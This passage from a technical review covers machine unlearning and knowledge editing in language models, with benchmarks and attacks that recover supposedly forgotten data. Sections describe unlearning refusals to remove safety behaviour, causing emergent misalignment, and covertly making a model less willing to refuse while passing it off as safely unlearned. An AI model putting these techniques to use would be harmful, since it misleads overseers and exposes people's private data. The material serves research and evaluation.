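When the ranking includes privacy, SimNPO comes first of the eight methods and gradient ascent comes last. Gradient ascent moves to first if privacy is left out. If utility were left out instead, RMU would score 0.48, ahead of SimNPO at 0.42.

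The ranking reverses because the retrained reference itself has a forgetting score of only 0.31. A model that never saw the authors still gets part of an answer right by guessing. Gradient ascent scores far higher, at 0.97, and its unnaturally bad predictions let an observer tell which records someone wanted removed. For a customer's address, that is a privacy leak, so the ranking that includes privacy seems right. A developer removing knowledge about pathogens would probably not mind if outsiders could tell, and might reasonably prefer the ranking without privacy.

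The tuning may have exaggerated the gap. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and utility, because their privacy score requires a retrained model for comparison. This favored settings that forget too much, and gentler versions of gradient ascent or NPO might have scored better on privacy.

Two comparisons from 2026 rank the methods differently again. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested four methods with the same retain loss on several models. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, weighted gradient ascent was best at both removing the forget-set answers and keeping the others. On the weapons questions, the task RMU was designed for, NPO beat RMU with the same model. It cut the biology score to 34.7%, compared with 36.3% for RMU, and kept 4.5 more points on MMLU. Unlearning was harder with the newer Qwen-3-8B. No standard method got its biology score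 below 42%, and all four lowered its MMLU score by 8 to 10 points, compared with one or two points in the original RMU experiments.

Kim and colleagues found that the number of facts to forget matters more than the choice among the older methods. With Llama-3.1-8B and two authors to forget, gradient ascent with a retain loss, NPO and SimNPO all had a forget quality of at least 0.70. With 20 authors, all three scored 0.00 and RMU scored 0.04, while TULIP scored 0.72. SimNPO scored 0.02 on the same task and model size for which Dorna and colleagues had ranked it first. The two results are compatible because forget quality is a p-value, and a value near zero means that the test can distinguish the two models but doesn't measure how different they are.

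NPO's failure with 20 authors is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' success on that task. They used an older model and reported each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. Each of these three papers also proposes its own method and finds that it generally does best, so the baselines may have been tuned less carefully. But with a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 authors, TULIP scored only 0.16, while LUNAR, a method that steers activations toward those that produce refusals, scored 0.37.

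### Damage to everything nearby

Much of the collateral damage comes from training the model to forget ordinary words along with the private ones. In "The customer lives at 14 Mill Lane", only the last few tokens are private, but a standard forget loss makes the whole sentence less probable. Qiu and colleagues give this as one reason simple methods harm general ability.

Wu and Zhou tested a remedy that applies the forget loss only to the top 20% of tokens in an answer. They rank the tokens by how much each one's probability changes when the nouns in the question are masked, combined with the model's uncertainty about that token. To measure the effect, they calculated the share of an answer that a model can complete once it has seen the beginning. For Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent cut this share from 0.84 to 0.42 on answers the model was meant to keep. With token selection, the share fell only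 to 0.63, and forgetting also improved. Applying the loss to so few tokens may leave traces elsewhere, and Wu and Zhou did not test whether an attacker could use them.

Unlearning can harm performance on related subjects even when general ability survives. After RMU, Zephyr-7B did about as well as before on college biology and college computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. It would be a poor choice for a hospital that wants a model that can explain how a vaccine works but can't help build a pathogen. The cause seems to be the retain set, because Wikipedia text contains too little to show the boundary between what to forget and what to keep. But RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, because text closer to the subject tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

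### Facts that the target implies

While these methods remove too much in some directions, they remove too little in others. The company's forget set might contain the question "Where does the customer live?" The same fact would also answer several questions that are not in the set:

- "What is the customer's postal address?" (rephrased)
- the original question with the customer's nickname in place of the name (subject replaced)
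- "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?" (relation reversed)
- "Which street does the customer's next-door neighbor live on?" (one step of reasoning)

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on three datasets with questions of these four kinds. The unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers, and the target facts were still present in their middle layers. This fits how the output-based losses work. They lower the probability of one wording, but another wording of the same fact can stay probable.

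The preprint *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) introduces PERMU, a method that creates perturbed versions of the forget examples and uses them to lower the probability of all the tokens associated with an answer together. It reports improvements of up to 50% in forgetting the target itself and up to 41% in forgetting what it implies. The gain is much smaller on one narrower measure, the probability of rephrased answers, which PERMU reduced by at most 4.1% on the original questions and 9.4% on rephrased ones, relative to other methods.

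How much of this counts as failure depends on the retain set. A model retrained without the address could not identify who lives at 14 Mill Lane, so an unlearned model has failed if it still can. But suppose a retained record gives the neighbor's address as 12 Mill Lane. The retrained model could then infer the customer's street, so an unlearned model that does the same still meets the definition of unlearning. If the customer wants the street removed too, that goes beyond unlearning in the strict sense.

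### New behaviors from RMU-style training

RMU pushes activations toward a random vector, but the same procedure works with a vector that represents a concept. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations that correspond fairly well to concepts such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. Huu-Tien and colleagues find such a direction by training a simple classifier to separate two sets of prompts that differ in the concept. They then train as in RMU, but the target is the original activation plus a multiple of that direction.

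The models still lost the hazardous knowledge, but they also changed in other ways. With a truthfulness direction, Zephyr-7B fell from 54.4% to 28.2% on the weapons questions and gained an average of 6.6 points on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness. With a direction from negative to positive sentiment, it correctly labeled 43.9% of negative film reviews, down from 82.5%. With a random vector, it labeled 77.1% correctly. Huu-Tien and colleagues also changed the models' refusals, stereotypes, language and ability to follow instructions.

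A random vector is unlikely to cause such an accident. Huu-Tien and colleagues prove that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given concept. By their formula, the chance of an overlap above 0.1 (where 1 is perfect alignment) is less than three in a billion with 4,096 dimensions. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, but the original RMU draws only non-negative entries, so the proof does not strictly cover it. Deliberate misuse is the more serious worry. Someone could also make a model more biased or less likely to refuse, then present it as safely unlearned. A tester who looked only at the weapons questions and MMLU would probably not notice.

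### Misalignment after narrow unlearning

Safety behavior is also learned, so the same techniques can remove it. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers made models unlearn refusal in one domain. The models began to comply with requests in that domain, as intended, but in some cases they also became misaligned in unrelated domains. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

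The effect was more likely to spread to concepts whose activations in the early layers resembled those of the target. Adding an ordinary training loss on a small retain set from the affected domains restored most of the lost alignment, while the model still refused less in the target domain. A retain set that covers only general knowledge might miss this kind of damage because it doesn't exercise the model's safety behavior.

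These experiments removed refusals, so they are weak evidence that forgetting an address or virology would make a model malicious. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears across many kinds of model and even with adapters of rank 1, but researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so far. The usual misalignment score can shift substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, and it does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Because unlearning often damages general ability, a model that produces incoherent answers could look misaligned when it is only broken. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful kind of training with a matched harmless one, and reports capability, coherence and refusal alongside misalignment.

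## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

Suppose the customer had moved from 14 Mill Lane to 9 Station Road instead of asking for erasure, and the company wanted its model to give the new address. This calls for a knowledge edit, a targeted change to the weights that replaces one fact with another. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here (the customer, lives at, 14 Mill Lane), and an edit changes the object.

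Unlearning is judged against the retrained reference, which would not have learned either address, whereas an edited model should confidently give 9 Station Road however the question is worded and answer everything unrelated as before. The company also needs no forget set, because an edit starts from a single sentence and its new ending.

### One fact at a time: ROME

Rank-one model editing (ROME) grew out of an attempt to find where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name. Across 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They kept the noise but restored one activation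 at a time to its original value. Doing this at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers accounted for most of this effect.

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the incoming activation into a list of numbers, *k*, and the second, *W*, multiplies that list to produce the block's output, *v* = *Wk*. ROME treats *W* as a store in which each key *k* identifies a subject and retrieves a value *v* that encodes facts about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

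1. It computes the key. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, records the input to *W* at the last token of the name, and averages the results to get *k*\*.
2. It chooses the value. With the weights fixed, it uses gradient descent to find an output *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats it as a tower.
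3. It changes *W* so that *k*\* retrieves *v*\*:

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the target value and the value *W* now gives. *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions the existing keys use most, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the change along them. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one.

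Editing one fact can change others with similar keys. In a simplified example that ignores *C*, each key has two numbers and each value has one. If *W* is (2, 1), the key (0.6, 0.8) retrieves 2. To make it retrieve 5, ROME adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to *W*, which becomes (3.8, 3.4). The key (0.8, −0.6) still retrieves 1 because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the key (1, 0), which overlaps with the edited key, now retrieves 3.8 instead of 2.

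Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. After each edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and did the same for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer cut that figure to 40.4%. A ROME edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" does not change its answer to "Which landmark is in Seattle?"

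### Thousands of facts: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME breaks down when someone applies it repeatedly. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, only 21.0% of the new facts worked. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, reached 96.7% by inserting the facts together. Its change to one layer is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

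*K*₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and *R* contains the differences between their wanted and current values. *C*₀ corresponds to *C* in ROME, but is multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. The formula gives the best compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones, and does not force every new fact to fit exactly.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, so that no single layer has to change very much. For each fact, the program first finds a target activation at layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap to that target, recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and continues upward until layer 8 closes the rest.

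A company would more likely make its edits over months than in one batch. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that models edited in sequence lose earlier edits as new ones are made. GPT-J lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent the damage by restricting the directions in which *W* may change. The program collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix *K*₀ and finds the directions that these keys hardly use, called the null space. A projection matrix *P* then removes every other direction from the edit, so that Δ*PK*₀ = 0 and

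(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

Every protected key retrieves what it did before, however large the edit. If (1, 0) is the only protected key in the small example, the edit can change only the second weight. Raising that weight from 1 to 4.75 makes (0.6, 0.8) retrieve 5, and (1, 0) still retrieves 2. But the key (0.8, −0.6), which ROME's edit did not affect, now retrieves −1.25 instead of 1 because it was not protected.

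Something similar seems to happen in real models. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits worked, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. But AlphaEdit's edits also lowered the model's score on facts about similar subjects, which should have stayed the same, from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and it holds only approximately for those because the program treats very small overlaps as zero.

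In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) nearly matched the original success rates on the same models, but AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer models such as Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' refusals.

### Ripple effects

When the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, other facts about him changed too, including his league and his country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. The table applies four of its tests to the Messi edit and gives ROME's accuracy on each kind of question. The figure in the first row is the lowest for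 any model and method tested, and the others are for GPT-2 XL.

| Question after the edit | Right answer | Accuracy on such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which team does Leo Messi play for? | Inter Miami | at least 86.8% |
| Which league does Messi's team play in? | Major League Soccer | 37.9% |
| Which team does Antonela Roccuzzo's husband play for? | Inter Miami | 37.7% |
| Who is Messi's mother? | The same as before | 37.6% |

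These scores include only successful edits and questions the model could answer before the edit, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures. An edited model might say that Messi plays for Inter Miami in the French league.

In a sample of 200 ROME failures on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, 45% of the replies were answers such as "unknown", 34.5% were a wrong name or unrelated text, and only 20.5% were the old answer. ROME's key helps explain this because it depends on the subject's name and not on the question. The same key is used for Messi's team, mother and nationality, and the edit replaces the whole value that the key retrieves.

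Telling the model at the start of the prompt to imagine that the new fact was true worked better. LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average this way than with ROME. But this edit exists only in the context window, so it is lost when the context is cleared.

Later methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, the edited models gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the dependent facts, but the edits also spoiled 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. With AlphaEdit, one of the five, the model answered 66.8% of the dependent facts correctly, but the edits spoiled 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed, the most of any method. The damage was greatest where the facts to preserve had keys close together.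 Huang and colleagues' own method, which plans the new values for related facts jointly and skips edits that look too risky, improved both kinds of score by at least 7%.

### Whether an edit survives fine-tuning

The company will probably fine-tune its edited model again, perhaps on next year's support records. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects earlier edits. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, in which a second network predicts the change to the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense or multi-step questions unrelated to the edits. Some runs updated all the weights, while others trained only a LoRA adapter or its variant DoRA, which treats the size and direction of the weights separately.

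Fine-tuning made most edits less reliable. On zsRE, a question-answering test that requires the model to produce the new answer itself, full fine-tuning lowered the edit success rate by a relative 38%, averaged over three models, and the two adapter methods lowered it by about 30%. Full fine-tuning had the worse average only because of Llama 2, where it lowered the rate by 74% and the adapters lowered it by 20% to 26%. The adapters did more damage on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, where they lowered the rate by about 20% and full fine-tuning lowered it by less than 5%. An adapter therefore may not preserve edits better than full fine-tuning on an untested model.

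AlphaEdit's edits decayed more than MEMIT's after LoRA fine-tuning, but AlphaEdit often started with a higher success rate. With 100 edits to Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 93% to 58% and MEMIT's from 86% to 76%. With 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's fell from 93% to 50% and MEMIT's from 51% to 47%. On GPT-2 XL, more of AlphaEdit's edits than MEMIT's still worked after fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it writes in directions that existing knowledge does not use, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edit without any penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gradient step changes *W* mainly along the keys that occur in the training text. Fine-tuning on text whose keys lie outside the edit's directions would leave the edit nearly untouched. Fine-tuning may also change earlier layers, so that "Space Needle" produces a different key and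 no longer retrieves the new value.

Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. After GPT-2 XL received 1,000 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning raised their success rate from 77.9% to 81.2%. One edit was supposed to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that edits in the same batch can conflict, for example when one raises the probability of "English" and another lowers it. If fine-tuning erases the second edit, the first can take effect. The new answers were common words, so some of the successes could also be lucky guesses.

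Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in pretraining. They chose facts that the model knew confidently, made edits until every one succeeded, and removed text related to either group from the fine-tuning data. After instruction training, Llama 3 8B retained these shares:

| Edit method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
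|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN (a second network computes the change) | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits look as durable as pretrained knowledge, but the two groups were at different levels when fine-tuning began. According to Wen and Zhang, the pretrained facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% during editing, and fine-tuning barely affected them after that. MALMEN's edits were still at 100% when fine-tuning began and fell during it. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining makes a fact durable by presenting it in many wordings, while an edit relies on one wording and a few layers.

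Further training could also erase an edit that the model had assigned a high probability. ROME raised the probability that GPT-2 XL would name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to 99.2%. After two training passes through unrelated web text, Intel was the most probable answer, Apple had dropped out of the top three, and the original answer, Microsoft, had not returned to it.

Freezing layers helped in one of the two studies. When Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the unedited layers of Llama 2, success on 100 AlphaEdit edits still fell from 96% to 72%. The results may differ because Wen and Zhang froze all the early layers that compute the key, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained every layer they had not edited.

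Cheng and colleagues also propose removing malicious edits by training only the edited layers. They report that this left 66% of edits working, compared with 98% after training all layers. However, in their main results for the same model, edit method and dataset, only 48% to 66% of edits still worked after training all layers, so the advantage is doubtful.

### Editing as a way to forget

An editor could also replace the address with a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning is a special case of editing in which the new object is empty, and that "I don't know" is how a chat model expresses an empty answer. The researchers tried to remove 40 real-world facts from Llama 2 7B and measured how much of the right answer remained in its replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. With AlphaEdit, the score was 0.08 on those facts and 0.69 on facts to keep. Gradient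 ascent with a retain loss did worse on both, at 0.30 and 0.62. ROME and MEMIT ruined the model, but worked well once the researchers merged several questions into one with a single refusal as the answer.

Those facts came from pretraining, but the company's model learned the address through fine-tuning. A more relevant test used invented contracts that the model had learned through fine-tuning. AlphaEdit scored 0.05 on the facts to forget but only 0.25 on the facts to keep, compared with 0.80 on the facts to keep for gradient ascent with a retain loss.

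Li and colleagues call retraining without the data the ideal, but a model retrained this way would probably guess at an answer rather than refuse. The edit can also leave a trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME update can help identify which layer someone edited, and that the changed matrix can help identify the relation.

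More seriously, the old fact may still be in the weights. When answers like "Microsoft" did not return, Wen and Zhang took this as a sign that ROME erases the original knowledge. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They used a few ROME edits to train a sparse mask, which blocks a small selection of weights. The mask also recovered the original answers for other edited facts. They attribute the edited answer to excessive attention inside the model, which stops it from giving the original one.

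The mask is stronger evidence than unrelated fine-tuning, because recovering a fact proves that the model still held it, while fine-tuning may fail to bring out a fact that is still there. The result concerns ROME edits that replaced one answer with another, so it does not show what happens when AlphaEdit installs a refusal. An edit may also fail to change the answer to the reversed question, "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?" Editing suits a customer who has moved and needs the address updated, but if a customer wants the address erased, it is safer to assume that an edit only suppresses it unless tests show that it is gone.

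## Testing whether the information is gone

Suppose the support company has trained the model to unlearn the address, and the model no longer gives it when an engineer asks. The address may be gone from the weights. It may also still be there, with the model failing to give it only in reply to that particular question, or the training may have damaged the model so badly that it can't answer much at all. Benchmarks give a first indication of which has happened. To find out more, engineers have to try to get the information back.

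### What the main benchmarks measure

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, comes closest to testing unlearning as it is defined. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author. A model can learn about these authors only from fine-tuning, so a tester can make the retrained reference by fine-tuning another copy of the model on every author except the 2, 10 or 20 to be forgotten.

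For each question about a forgotten author, the tester computes

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that remembers that an author's father was a florist might give the right answer 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, a ratio of 0.25. A model that never saw the author has little reason to prefer "florist", so its ratio should be closer to 1. The tester rewords the right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence it used.

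Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's. For every possible value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that lie below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability that a gap at least that large would arise by chance if the models did not differ.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and differences are harder to find with few questions. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.4 with two authors (40 questions), but less than one in a million with 20 authors (400 questions). *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the score also changes significantly when testers use the original right answers instead of the reworded ones.

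*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of its six criteria protect the owner of the data by requiring that the model not continue passages word for word, answer questions about them, or reveal that they were in its training data. The other three protect the company running the model by requiring that the model keep its other abilities and that unlearning still work for large forget sets and for requests that arrive one after another. For the books, the retain set is a fan wiki, so the model should forget the novels but retain information from the wiki, such as the list of spells.

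To check whether a model reveals its training data, Lee and colleagues compare its loss on the forget set with its loss on similar texts that it never saw. Their measure, AUC, is in effect the chance that a random forget-set text has the higher loss of the two. They then calculate

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

If the reference model has an AUC of 0.5 and the unlearned model 0.95, the leakage is +0.9. The forget-set texts have become less probable than unseen ones, which reveals that they were in the forget set. A negative score means that they are still too probable. Most of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested reduced copying and correct answers to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

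Neither RWKU, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, nor WMDP includes a reference model retrained without the target material, so neither can establish that a model resembles one that never learned it. RWKU tests real-world knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences, questions, adversarial prompts and checks for whether text was in the training data. WMDP, as Kim and colleagues describe it, has 3,668 four-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Yoon and colleagues conclude that RWKU measures how well a method suppresses knowledge and that WMDP measures whether a capability has declined.

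### How a refusal can outscore the reference

Many testers measure forgetting by word overlap. One common score, ROUGE-L recall, is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. Here is how three models might do when asked where the customer lives:

| Model | Reply | Overlap with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The customer lives at 14 Mill Lane | 7 of 7 words, 1.00 |
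| Retrained reference | The customer lives at 22 Church Road | 4 of 7 words, 0.57 |
| Model that refuses everything | I can't help with that | 0 of 7 words, 0.00 |

If lower scores are better, the refusing model gets the best result, even though it behaves nothing like the reference model. A test on retained facts would detect this, because the model would also refuse to explain the refund policy. But a model that refuses only questions about this customer would pass both tests with the address still in its weights.

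Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers use TOFU's questions without its retrained reference model and count a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE partly shares this weakness. Its privacy score uses the reference model, but its scores for copying and question answering treat less overlap as better.

### Attacking models that pass

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at UMass Amherst and Microsoft tested whether a good TOFU score means that the information is hard to recover. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. Four of these, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the model's weights. The other two change only its input, SPUL by adding a short trained prompt and ICUL by adding sample answers, including a wrong one to the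 question being asked.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Replies that leaked under attack, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not attacked |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not attacked |

Gupta and colleagues attacked only the four methods that change the weights, because the scores of SPUL and ICUL collapsed as the number of authors grew. A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions about two authors in eight styles, such as role play and multiple choice, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

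In Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), 87.5% of replies leaked before unlearning, and the four methods lowered the rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. The three methods with a forget quality above 0.91 leaked in 72.8% to 75.3% of replies. The abstract extends that range to 84.3%, but that figure belongs to RMU, which scored 0.765. With 40 questions, a score of 0.765 corresponds to a largest gap of 6/40 and 0.919 to 5/40, so RMU's lower score means very little. The paper describes the result as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

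Some of the leaks are clearly genuine. One NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how an author's artist father and sociologist mother had shaped the author's style, which nobody could have guessed. The paper's main example is less convincing because the answer could be guessed from the author's surname. A SimNPO model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti.

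The scoring also has problems. One person checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the scoring model had counted an invented answer as a leak. It gave 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. In the third, it gave a real leak 0.190, just under the threshold. Across all 1,280 replies, its scores correlated with word overlap at 0.92. Gupta and colleagues treat this as support for the scoring, but a wrong answer in the right form also overlaps, as the Church Road reply shows.

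A control model trained without the two authors would have shown how much these errors matter. Gupta and colleagues report no results from attacking one, although they needed such a model to calculate forget quality. It would have guessed some answers, such as an author's gender, and invented others that the scoring might have counted as leaks. The unlearned models' 73% leak rate would be strong evidence that they still held the facts if the control had leaked in 20% of replies, but little evidence if it had leaked in 65%. The word-for-word replies suggest that a good part of the leakage is real, but the study doesn't show how much.

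Translating the questions into seven other languages, without adversarial rewriting, produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies (3%), where a leak meant a word overlap above 0.3. This measure could miss a correct answer in another script if the model replied in the language of the question, and the leak rate was zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which unlearning in one language did not carry over to others, so the low rate may not hold elsewhere.

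### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further to see whether the information returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Training on the forget set may teach the model the same facts the test is meant to detect. It is also hard to decide how fast the model must relearn them to show that the information was never removed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid these problems by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing the model on others.

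They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should not end up with predictably different weights. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it:

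1. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrain it on four fifths of the facts, 628 questions.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to get dates wrong, the retraining should undo that tendency and also restore the dates it left out. If those dates are gone, learning other dates can't restore them. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

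Deeb and Roger tried gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. They also made RMU so aggressive that the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, but they could still recover the years it was meant to forget.

Results differed for facts learned in fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger tested by teaching the model randomly generated birthdays and then making it unlearn them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. TOFU and MUSE both add their facts by fine-tuning. *SoK* (2025) notes that this makes the knowledge separate and easier to control, so good scores on these benchmarks may not carry over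 to pretrained knowledge. The birthday results are mildly encouraging for the support company, since its model learned the address from fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can find facts known to be present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts stayed where they were. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. A failure to recover facts is weaker evidence than a success, because if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not bring back the others. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

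### Traces in the token probabilities

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, recovered information without retraining. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters until the models had memorized everything. They then used five methods to make the models unlearn one kind of information about a few of these people, and examined the probabilities the models gave to possible values.

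Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the right answer, so the right postcode can become less probable than postcodes that never appeared in training. Someone who can read the probabilities can then identify it by how improbable it is. One model, unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, produced only nonsense when asked for postcodes and got a perfect score for forgetting. Hu and colleagues report recovering nearly 97% of the characters in the forgotten postcodes from the same model. But the test covered only five people, so this means about one wrong character in 30.

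Training a model to answer "I don't know" hid the values even less. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is 20 or more years out, the average error on birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03 when the researchers considered only the probabilities of plausible years. NPO resisted recovery best, although a broader search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. Lowering the precision of the weights had brought back forgotten knowledge in other research, but by itself it recovered little here.

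These were fine-tuned facts, and the five methods included gradient ascent with a retain loss, which had seemed to remove the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's test. The two studies used different models and settings, so the method may have worked better in one of them. A fact might also survive in a form that retraining doesn't bring back. A model could then pass a relearning test and still reveal the address to someone who reads its probabilities.

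### Why recovery tests need negative controls

Hu and colleagues also applied their recovery method to a model fine-tuned without the forgotten values, and the method's error stayed near chance. That model is a negative control. Because it is known not to hold the information, anything a test "recovers" from it must come from guessing or from the test itself.

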